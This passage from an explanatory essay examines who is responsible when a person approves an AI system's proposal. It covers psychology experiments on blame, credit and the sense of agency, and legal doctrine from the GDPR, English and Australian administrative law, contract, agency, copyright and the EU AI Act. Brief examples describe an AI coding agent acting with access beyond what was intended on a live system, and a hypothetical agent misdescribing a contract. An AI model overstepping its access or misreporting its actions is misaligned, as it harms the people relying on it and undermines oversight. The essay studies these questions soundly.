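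If the engineer knew about the extra access and let Kiro use it on a live system without looking at what it proposed, the engineer was reckless. If the engineer had no reason to suspect the extra access, they had a good excuse, and the fault lies with the people who managed access. Amazon said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that one engineer's carelessness was not the whole problem.

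## How do approvers and onlookers divide responsibility?

Amazon had a commercial reason to blame the user rather than Kiro. Researchers have asked people with nothing at stake how they would divide responsibility between a person and an AI system. They have also put people in the approver's position to see how responsible approvers feel.

### A drone with one way out

In *Don't blame me*, Cedric Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each video, a problem arose, such as bad weather, and an alarm handed control to the participant. When the video ended, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), which describes a matching task, explains that a fixed menu of actions, such as landing or flying higher, made the task easier for people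 who had never flown a drone.

Some participants could choose any of the six actions. For others, an AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The researchers scripted the AI so that the right action was always available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone had a bad outcome to judge. Participants then rated their own responsibility on a 7-point scale.

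People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood the situation less well. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six actions, so even one alternative seems to have been enough to increase it.

With one available action, the task resembled an approval gate, because the AI proposed something and the person accepted or rejected it. But if Maya rejects a command, the customer records stay where they are, whereas rejecting the only action did nothing to save the drone. Faas and colleagues call such a rejection a pseudo-choice, and participants in this group made it in only 22 of about 700 decisions. The result therefore applies best to approvers who can't usefully refuse.

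People offered one action also decided faster and more accurately. The gain in accuracy is unsurprising, because their only possible error in the scored flights was failing to take that action. More surprisingly, accuracy did not measurably improve when the AI cut the options from six to two.

The participants were not drone operators, and no real drone crashed. It is also unclear whether people who felt less responsible held the AI more responsible. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change with the number of options, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

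### When the AI does more of the thinking

Onlookers also hold a person less responsible when an AI system does more of the work. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 adults to read one of three versions of a case in which a legal recommendation gave too little weight to mitigating information. Participants then rated the human reviewer and the AI on 7-point scales. The last column of the table shows how much they thought the decision reflected the reviewer's own judgement.

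| What the AI and the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility | Reviewer's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI organised documents, and the reviewer assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 | 5.66 |
| The AI drafted a recommendation, which the reviewer could inspect, revise or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 | 4.70 |
| The AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.88 |

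About two-thirds of the fall in the reviewer's rated responsibility came when the AI started drafting the recommendation, even though the reviewer could still examine the evidence and reject the draft. Reducing the review to a superficial check made less difference. By these ratings, even someone who approves an AI's proposal after careful thought seems a good deal less responsible than someone who works out the same proposal alone.

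The AI also gained more responsibility than the reviewer lost. Between the last two versions, its rating rose by 1.54 points while the reviewer's fell by 0.57. The two ratings came from slightly different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but readers don't seem to have been dividing a fixed amount of responsibility.

Readers assigned the least responsibility to the reviewer who checked least, possibly because they assumed that a brief check was all the job required. Negligence usually makes people more to blame, so readers might have rated this reviewer more harshly if they had learned that the reviewer was supposed to study the evidence and didn't.

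Liu and Li acknowledge that their three versions differed simultaneously in what the AI could do, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could intervene. Their responsibility scale also averaged answers about legal responsibility, accountability, blame and the duty to prevent errors, and those answers could have moved in different directions. The readers were all aged 18 to 35, and none were legal experts.

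They also can't establish why 18 of the 318 people they recruited are missing from the results. The missing 18 are unlikely to explain the main finding, because even if all of them had read the last version and given the reviewer the maximum rating, that version's average would have risen by only about half a point.

### When only the person's position changes

*In the loop, out of sync*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, describes a third experiment, which kept the AI's task the same and varied the person's role. Its 260 participants read about a hospital whose AI triage system misclassified a patient, who died as a result. In one version, the system needed a nurse's authorisation. In another, the nurse intervened only when necessary, and in another, the hospital had effectively given up control once the system was running.

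Participants gave the nurse almost the same responsibility under the approval gate as under the veto arrangement. When she had neither, they gave her more than 1.39 standard deviations less. They rated the AI's responsibility effectively the same in all three versions.

These participants barely distinguished a gate from a veto, although Baum and Laux think the two give a person different kinds of causal role. Perhaps the participants cared mainly about whether the nurse could have prevented the death, which she could have done under either arrangement.

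This result is compatible with the legal experiment, where the reviewer's responsibility fell steadily as the AI took on more, because the two experiments changed different things. Liu and Li changed how much of the thinking the reviewer did, while the triage experiment changed only the nurse's position. Onlookers can hold people more responsible both for doing more of the thinking and for being able to stop a mistake. That would also explain why ratings of the AI rose when it did more of the legal analysis but stayed level when it made the same triage error in every version.

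This explanation is tentative because the legal scenarios also changed the reviewer's chances to intervene. To test it, researchers could give every nurse the same power to refuse and vary only whether she studies the patient's record or approves immediately. None of the three experiments did this, so they don't directly show how onlookers judge rubber-stamping.

In a second triage experiment, with 520 people, the researchers also varied how well the hospital had set up the system. They used two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons the relevant people would consider decisive, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and where it may fail.

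When the system failed these conditions, participants put more blame on the IT staff who had designed it and the board that had commissioned it. The researchers call this effect pronounced, but it accounted for only about 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings. The nurse's rating did not change significantly. This fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, since evidence of bad design increased the blame on others without significantly reducing it for the person closest to the failure.

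### Less credit, but not less blame

An approver may also want credit when things go well. Suppose Maya glances at a command and approves it, and the command safely clears the test data and saves the company a large storage bill. Her manager might thank her, but it is hard to say what she did to earn the thanks.

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that people can be to blame for a harm simply because they were careless, but to deserve credit for a good result they have to put in effort, show talent or sacrifice something. Someone who publishes AI-written text after barely looking at it can therefore deserve full blame for its errors and little credit for its merits. If much of people's work comes to consist of supervising AI systems, there may be many of what the philosophers call achievement gaps, where people produce good results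 that they can't claim as achievements.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested the idea on 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and published it. Robin either used a standard language model, used one trained further on Robin's own past writing, or wrote the post by hand with information from the internet. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

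Robin got less credit for a useful post written with the standard model than for one written by hand, by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China. A programming error spoiled the data on handwritten posts in Singapore. For a harmful post, using the standard model did not significantly change Robin's blame in the United States or China, but British participants blamed Robin about 11 points more.

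Publishing the post is much like approving a command, since the AI wrote the text and nothing goes online until Robin agrees. But Robin only skimmed the post in every version, even the handwritten one, so the experiment can't show whether Robin would have earned more credit by checking the AI's text carefully.

Robin got more credit for having contributed earlier. Participants gave Robin about as much credit for using the personalised model as for writing by hand, and some explained that the model's output drew on Robin's own work. If the same is true of approvers, Maya might get more credit for a good deletion when the agent was following retention rules she had written, even if she approved it just as quickly.

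Because of this asymmetry, approvers gain little when the AI does well but still take the blame when it does badly. As Earp and colleagues point out, this could discourage people from using AI or from admitting that they use it. They collected their data in 2023, and attitudes may have changed as more people use AI at work.

Some people do admit it, even when they have a lot of credit to lose. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (23 November 2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their method finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Earlier methods were either almost as fast, or fast enough but reliant on randomness.

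In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a post on his theoretical computer science blog, Aaronson (2026) quotes the researchers' statement about how they did the work. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically the model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then carefully verified, simplified and clarified the work. Aaronson adds that his wife, Dana, had spent roughly two years on the problem.

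The three researchers did far more than Robin. They in effect gave a very thorough considered approval, and the judgement that the method works is their own. They deserve credit for verifying and explaining it but, by their own account, not for thinking of it. If they had published a flawed proof, they could hardly have escaped blame by saying the ideas were the AI's, because they had taken on the job of checking them.

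AI developers are also automating some of the checking. Aaronson reports that on the same day Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of another famous conjecture in computer science, along with versions that a computer can verify. He says this certifies their correctness well beyond what journals normally demand. People who publish such proofs can still earn credit for making them understandable.

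### The feeling of having done it

Approvers may also feel that an outcome is not their doing, whatever others think. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. They distinguish the immediate feeling of having done something from the judgement people make when they think about it afterwards.

Researchers can ask people whether they judge that they caused an outcome, but they usually measure the feeling of having caused it indirectly. When people deliberately cause something to happen, they tend to experience the action and its effect as closer together in time than they really were. Psychologists call this intentional binding, and they look for it by asking people to estimate the short interval between the two.

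*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used this method to study people who give instructions to a computer. In the second experiment, 50 people played a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds, players chose the direction with an arrow key, the computer repeated it aloud, and the ghost moved. In other rounds, they pressed the space bar, and the computer announced a direction at random.

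Players perceived the interval between their key press and the computer's voice as shorter than it was, which suggests that they felt they had made the computer speak. They didn't perceive the interval between the voice and the ghost's movement as shorter, whichever key they had pressed. But when they had chosen the direction, they mostly said that they had caused the ghost to move, and when they had pressed the space bar, they mostly said that they hadn't.

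Pressing the space bar is like approving an unread command, because the person starts an action without knowing what it will be. Pressing an arrow key is more like typing the command oneself. A considered approval falls between the two, since the approver knows what action she is starting but didn't come up with it. The experiment doesn't show whether knowing the action is enough for people to judge that they caused the result, or whether they must also have chosen the action.

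The evidence about feelings is also weaker than it looks. The interval that showed no binding started with the computer's voice rather than the player's key press, so it may be a poor measure of how players connected their own action with the ghost's movement. Didion and colleagues also acknowledge that an online game is very different from systems whose actions have serious consequences.

Still, Didion and colleagues cite earlier research that also found a weaker sense of agency under automation. In one experiment, people felt less agency when a computer gave them a lot of help, even when the help brought them closer to their goals. Another study found something similar with automated air traffic control systems. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility can't rely on the immediate feeling of agency, and should add friction that makes people stop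 and reflect.

People's sense of agency and their judgements of their own responsibility can move in opposite directions. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack. They reported less responsibility when they interacted with an AI, but indirect measurements showed a stronger sense of agency in morally difficult situations.

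*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) separates agency over a decision from agency over the action and over its outcome. Maya could have a strong sense that she clicked the button but no sense that she decided what to delete.

### Why these judgements don't settle who acted

People can feel that they did something they didn't do. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Wegner and others in which a participant wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides. An experimenter stood behind them and reached through the sleeves, so that the arms looked like the participant's own. Participants reported some control over these arms, particularly when they heard instructions announcing each movement in advance. An approver also learns about an action shortly before it happens, which may contribute to her sense of control.

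*Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) notes that people can also make the opposite mistake, failing to feel in control even when they play a central causal role. If Maya had felt no control when she clicked, the database would still have lost the customer records because of her click.

Considered judgements are also unreliable evidence of what someone did. In a study by Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall, people who worked with a computer partner judged that they had caused an outcome when the experimenters told them they had. In the drone experiment, participants with several options felt responsible for a crash that none of them could have prevented. Feeling responsible may have been reasonable, since they chose an action without knowing that it would fail. But how responsible they felt depended on how many buttons they could press, which had no effect on whether the drone crashed.

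The evidence from onlookers has a different problem, because researchers mostly didn't ask them whose action it was. Participants in the triage experiments rated moral responsibility, and those who read about Robin rated credit and blame. Liu and Li asked whether the decision reflected the reviewer's own judgement, but not who made it. If British readers blame Robin more for using AI and American readers don't, it doesn't follow that who published the post depends on the reader's country.

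There is a better case for considering public opinion when deciding who should answer for a harm. The triage researchers argue that people may see responsibility rules that clash with their intuitions as arbitrary or unfair, and may then be less willing to follow them. So a hospital has a practical reason to care that people blame a nurse who can veto an AI's action as much as one who must approve it first. But if people still blamed her when the veto button was broken, the hospital should tell them it was broken.

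## To whom does the law attribute an approved outcome?

A court may have to decide who is legally responsible for a patient's death when the nurse's veto button was broken, whatever the public thinks of the nurse. Judges and legislators were dealing with unread approvals long before AI, but they have no general rule about whose act the result is. Each field of law attributes outcomes for its own purpose, so the same one-second approval can bind a person in one field and have no legal effect in another.

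### When a credit score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read this as requiring a human in the loop. On that reading, a bank might comply by having an employee click to confirm each refusal that its software proposes.

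The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

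Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a serious enough effect. The CJEU found that SCHUFA's score met all three conditions. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. As for the effect, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer a loan if the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that where a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing it is itself a decision.

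The court was worried that if the score were only a preparatory step, OQ would be unable to get the explanation she had a right to. SCHUFA would not have to provide it, and the bank could not, because lenders generally don't have the information. The ruling therefore attributes a decision to the company that knows how the score was produced. The CJEU also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an agency may produce such scores only if a contract makes them necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

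Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The same score could therefore count as a decision if the bank receiving it nearly always follows it, but only as information if the bank often doesn't. As with approval rates, how often a bank follows the score does not show whether its staff read the files. Whether they do could matter a great deal to OQ, because only careful staff would have a chance of noticing that some of her data was wrong.

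Regulators have looked more directly at what the reviewer does. In guidelines on automated decision-making revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities warned that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying an automated result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. The 1.2-second signatures that ProPublica reported at Cigna would hardly meet this standard.

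The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown their involvement was much more than symbolic. The United Kingdom put the idea into statute in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

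Data protection law thus disregards some approvals that Baum and Laux's causal definition includes. Under the European guidelines, a refusal can count as solely automated even if it would not have happened without an employee's approval.

The CJEU returned to trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the customer's interest in the explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

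### When an official follows someone else's view

Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, is concerned more with whether the right person made a decision than with whether a machine did. The classic English case is *Lavender (H.) & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), in which the housing minister had refused planning permission for mining under a policy of always refusing it in certain reserved areas if the Minister of Agriculture objected.

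Hutchings (2016), in *Delegation of Functions*, quotes the judge's reason for quashing the refusal of permission: "it was not he who made the decision for which Parliament made him responsible". By Davidson's test, the refusal was the housing minister's act. He could also have decided otherwise, since the policy was his own. But Parliament had given the power to him, and he had let the Minister of Agriculture's view settle the matter. The court did not treat the refusal as a valid decision by the Minister of Agriculture either, since that minister had no power to make it.

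Ministers do not have to consider every case themselves. Under a principle from the 1943 case *Carltona*, officials in a minister's department can exercise the minister's powers without formal delegation. A refusal can therefore count as the minister's decision even if the minister has never heard of the applicant, provided that a suitable official has considered the case. The law attributes the official's judgement to the minister, much as Hobbes attributes a representative's actions to the person who authorised them.

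Courts have also accepted approvals that involve very little thought. Hutchings says the independent judgement required of a decision-maker is in some contexts "not a lot", particularly where the question is technical. The Greater London Council, for example, allowed cinemas to show any film that the British Board of Film Censors had passed. Its rules let it ban such a film, but it had never done so. In 1976, the Court of Appeal held that keeping this veto was enough to prevent the arrangement from being an unlawful transfer of the council's power. A court that reasoned in the same way about an AI system would accept a human power to reject the system's proposals as sufficient, even if nobody had ever used it.

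A later case is closer to approving an AI system's recommendation. The Audit Commission, which rated English councils, automatically downgraded a council to "weak" if another inspectorate gave the council's social services no stars. Ealing council challenged its rating. Cirell and Bennett, in *The CPAs Achilles heel*, report that the High Court agreed with Ealing, holding that a body with power to make judgements must normally apply its own mind to the questions that determine them. The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2005. According to Hutchings, it held that the commission had adopted the inspectorate's method of weighting scores as its own, and it distinguished *Lavender* because the inspectorate's method was transparent and objective.

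Transparency was decisive because the commission could see what it was adopting. Zeiser's remedy is similar: make a tool's values visible. The commission's example suggests that an official may lawfully follow a published scoring formula without rethinking each case, but would have a weaker legal position when following an AI system whose criteria nobody can state. The inspectorate's expertise also helped the commission's case, so a court might want evidence that the AI system is reliable.

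Two other cases in Hutchings show what an official must consider. In one, a judge quashed a temporary traffic order because there was no evidence that the legal officers responsible had considered whether to make it, rather than only whether it was drafted correctly. An approver who checks a deletion command for typing errors but never considers whether the data should be deleted would be making the same mistake. In the other, a council's cabinet adopted a policy on wheelchair-accessible taxis that a committee had worked out in detail. The Court of Appeal said that the cabinet did not have to study every argument but needed to know the main ones, and the cabinet had received too little information.

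A person who proves that an official rubber-stamped a decision may still gain nothing. In the taxi case, the court left the policy in place because the challenge came too late. Courts may also refuse to intervene when the outcome would very probably have been the same if the decision had been made properly, and in one nightclub licensing case a judge dismissed the complaint as an "arid technicality". This is reasonable if the only concern is whether the applicant got the right result, but less satisfactory if applicants are also entitled to have the responsible person consider their case.

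### A letter its sender had not read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered a letter that a tax official had not read before it went out. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. After speaking to both of them, the official entered some details into a computer template, which generated the letter. The letter said that the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015.

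Pintarich paid on time with money borrowed from a bank that had seen the letter. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power to cancel the rest and could not decide again.

All three judges of the Federal Court of Australia thought that the letter, on its natural reading, offered to settle the whole debt. Two of them nevertheless ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The official had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay, and had made no decision about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that a senior colleague had to approve any reduction above A$75,000.

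The majority could rely on the wording of the statute, which in Pintarich's situation allowed the tax office to cancel interest only if it was "satisfied" of certain things, and nobody had been satisfied of them. The majority accepted that people might see the result as unfair.

Justice Kerr dissented. He said a court should ask whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. This official was doing his job, had the legal authority to cancel the interest, and deliberately caused the letter to go out. Kerr compared him to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error in it, and signs it without checking. He added that a court order is still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended.

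Kerr also thought that technology was making the majority's test outdated. Australian departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and some statutes provided for a computer program's decision to stand as the agency's. If a decision always needs a human mental process, it is hard to say what these systems produce. But the majority treated the test as a general statement that might not apply to every issue. They discussed an earlier case in which two organisations applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. By granting one application, the council had also decided to refuse the other, without needing to think about the refusal separately.

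The dissent is more persuasive about letters that people receive and rely on. Neither Pintarich nor his bank could find out what the official had been thinking. If an official approves an AI system's proposal to grant a permit without reading it, the agency could use the majority's reasoning to argue that it never granted the permit. A citizen could make the same argument against a refusal that no official read, but agencies know far more than citizens about what their officials read.

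The tax office might also have won on the narrower ground that the letter was a decision made by mistake and therefore invalid, but Kerr noted that it chose not to argue this. That argument would have brought the case closer to *Lavender*, where the minister's refusal was a defective decision that a court could set aside. A court that treats a rubber-stamped approval as a defective decision recognizes both that the official acted and that the official did not exercise judgment, whereas the majority did not recognize that the official acted.

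### Signing without reading

Pintarich tried to argue on appeal that the letter was a contract, but the judges would not let him because he had not raised this at trial. What a person was thinking matters much less in contract law. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which excluded the seller's liability if the machine didn't work. The machine soon jammed, and the English court held that her signature bound her whether or not she had read the document, unless there was fraud or misrepresentation.

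The rule protects the other party, who can see a signature but not whether the signer understood the document. A narrow exception covers people who sign something fundamentally different from what they believed it to be, but it rarely helps the careless. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), an elderly widow with broken glasses signed a document that she thought gave her house to her nephew, but it transferred the house to his business associate. The House of Lords held her to the document, partly because a building society had relied on it to lend money.

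Suppose the coding agent asks Maya to accept a two-year contract for cloud storage, and she clicks without reading. If she has authority to buy storage, her company will generally owe the money. It will probably owe it even if the agent described the contract as a free trial, because the exception for misrepresentation mainly concerns what the other party said, and here the false description came from the company's own software.

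Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, a person can ratify an act that someone did for them without authority by adopting it afterwards. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, gives a ratified act the same effect as if it had been authorised from the start. However, ratification does not bind a person who did not know the material facts and "was unaware of such lack of knowledge".

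The last condition distinguishes people who are mistaken from people who choose not to look. Suppose an employee orders servers without permission and tells the manager, who says "fine". If the employee left out that the contract runs for three years, and the manager thought the account was complete, the approval does not bind the company. If the manager knew the employee had not mentioned the terms and said "fine" anyway, the approval binds the company. Under the *Restatement*'s commentary, such a manager has chosen to take the risk, and a court may infer that choice when someone knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, but approved without investigating.

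Under this rule, an approver can't reduce her responsibility simply by reading less. If Maya knows she hasn't opened the command, she knows she lacks the facts, so the rule would hold her to her approval. If she carefully reads a false description and has no reason to doubt it, the rule would release her. The rule is hardest to apply to an approver who clicks from habit and no longer notices that she isn't reading. Taken literally, the condition might release her too, but fifty-nine unread prompts would give a court good grounds for the inference.

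The comparison with ratification is limited in two ways. First, Maya approves the command before the agent acts, so she authorises it rather than ratifying it. Second, the *Restatement* does not regard a computer program as an agent in the legal sense. Its commentary describes programs as instruments of the people who use them, whose malfunctions have the same legal consequences as those of any other instrument. So if the coding agent exceeds its instructions, there may be no unauthorised agent whose act the company could adopt or disown, and the law may treat the act as the company's use of a faulty tool.

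Approval after the event can also come too late. Hutchings describes an English case in which a council officer without the necessary authority signed an order that gave the council full control of a man's house. A committee later approved the order, but the Court of Appeal held that this could not validate it because it had taken immediate effect. In another case, a council started proceedings against a shop for Sunday trading before properly considering whether to do so, and its later consideration was enough for the proceedings to continue. Likewise, a person who reviews an AI agent's work can still change the result if the job is half-finished, but not if the agent has already completed a deletion.

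### Choosing an AI's output

Authorisation is enough to make someone a party to a contract, but it does not make them the author of a work. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that people own the copyright in what AI systems generate for them only where a human has determined enough of the expressive elements. Prompts alone did not give users that much control with the technology then generally available, because they conveyed ideas and the system determined how those ideas were expressed.

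The Office illustrated this with a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The system followed some of the instructions, but it also determined the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and gave it a human hand.

The Copyright Office rejected the argument that users become authors of an AI-generated image by adopting it. On that argument, a user who rejects several images before accepting one is like a painter who keeps an accidental splash. The Office disagreed because Jackson Pollock, though he could not predict where every drop of paint would land, chose the colours, layers and placement and carried out those choices with his own body. A user who picks from outputs they did not control has only made a selection.

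The number of selections doesn't change this. Jason Allen said he used at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, but in 2023 the Office refused to register it unless he disclaimed the parts the AI had generated. He sued in 2024. But people can claim copyright in what they add, such as edits, their own drawings that remain visible in the output, or a creative arrangement of many AI-generated parts. So even careful approval gives Maya no copyright in a program that the coding agent wrote, though she might have copyright in substantial changes she makes to it.

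The copyright does not go to the machine either. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the author of a work must, in the first instance, be a human being. The court noted that the copyright statute refers to authors' lifespans and heirs, which machines do not have. It did not decide whether making and using the system could make Thaler himself the author, because he had given up that argument earlier. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

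Under these rules, a picture can have no author, and anyone may copy it. Copyright exists to encourage human creativity, and the public loses little when a work is free to use. A similar result would be troubling if the law were deciding who must compensate a victim. Other countries have adopted different rules. The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defined the author of a computer-generated work as whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation, even if that person did nothing creative.

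Authorship in this sense requires more than credit does. A mathematician may deserve credit for checking an AI's proof, but checking it does not make them the author of its text.

### Duties before anything goes wrong

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring and assessing consumers' credit. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something they must be able to remain aware of.

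Awareness is a weak protection, given Parasuraman and Manzey's findings. But the Act puts the main duties on companies rather than on the overseer. The provider must build a system that people can oversee, and under Article 26 the deployer, the organisation using the system, must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If Maya had to check two hundred high-risk decisions an hour, her employer's conduct would come under legal scrutiny before hers.

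Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires a different kind of involvement from the one lawyers usually find in Article 22 of the GDPR. An overseer's job is to correct a process, which does not require approving each output. A company could therefore satisfy one rule and break the other. For example, a supervisor who watches a hiring system and can halt it might be an effective overseer, but if nobody considers the individual applicants, their rejections may still count as solely automated.

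Article 14 does require approval in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for policing and border control. A second approver helps only if the two people's errors are reasonably independent. If each catches half of the false matches and their errors are fully independent, together they catch three-quarters, but if both rely on the same misleading similarity, the second adds little. Separate verification is meant to address this, but two people working separately can still both trust the same machine.

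These rules were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU's institutions agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

Some financial regulators doubt that human approval should carry so much weight. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. A bank can follow that advice without deciding whose act each approved transaction is, as long as it decides in advance who is accountable for the system.

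The table sets out what approval must involve in each field and where the result then belongs.

| Field | What approval must involve | To whom the law attributes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection: Article 22 of the GDPR | Real review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision | The organisation, as a human decision, if the review is real; otherwise the decision is solely automated, and a company whose score plays a determining role has itself made a decision |
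| English administrative law | Some independent judgement on the merits, though sometimes very little on technical questions | The minister or body that holds the power; if it did not use its own judgement, a court may quash the decision |
| Australian administrative law: the majority in *Pintarich* | A conclusion reached by a mental process, and an outward act expressing it | The public body, if both are present; otherwise nobody has made a decision |
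| Contract | A signature, read or unread, in the absence of fraud or misrepresentation | The signer, or the organisation for which the signer has authority to act |
| Ratification in American agency law | Knowledge of the material facts, or awareness of lacking it | The person who ratifies, as if they had authorised the act from the start |
| American copyright | Human control over the expressive elements; selecting an output is not enough | The human, for their own contribution; nobody, for the rest |
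| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The ability to understand, question, override and stop the system | It does not attribute individual outcomes; the provider must make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign capable people |
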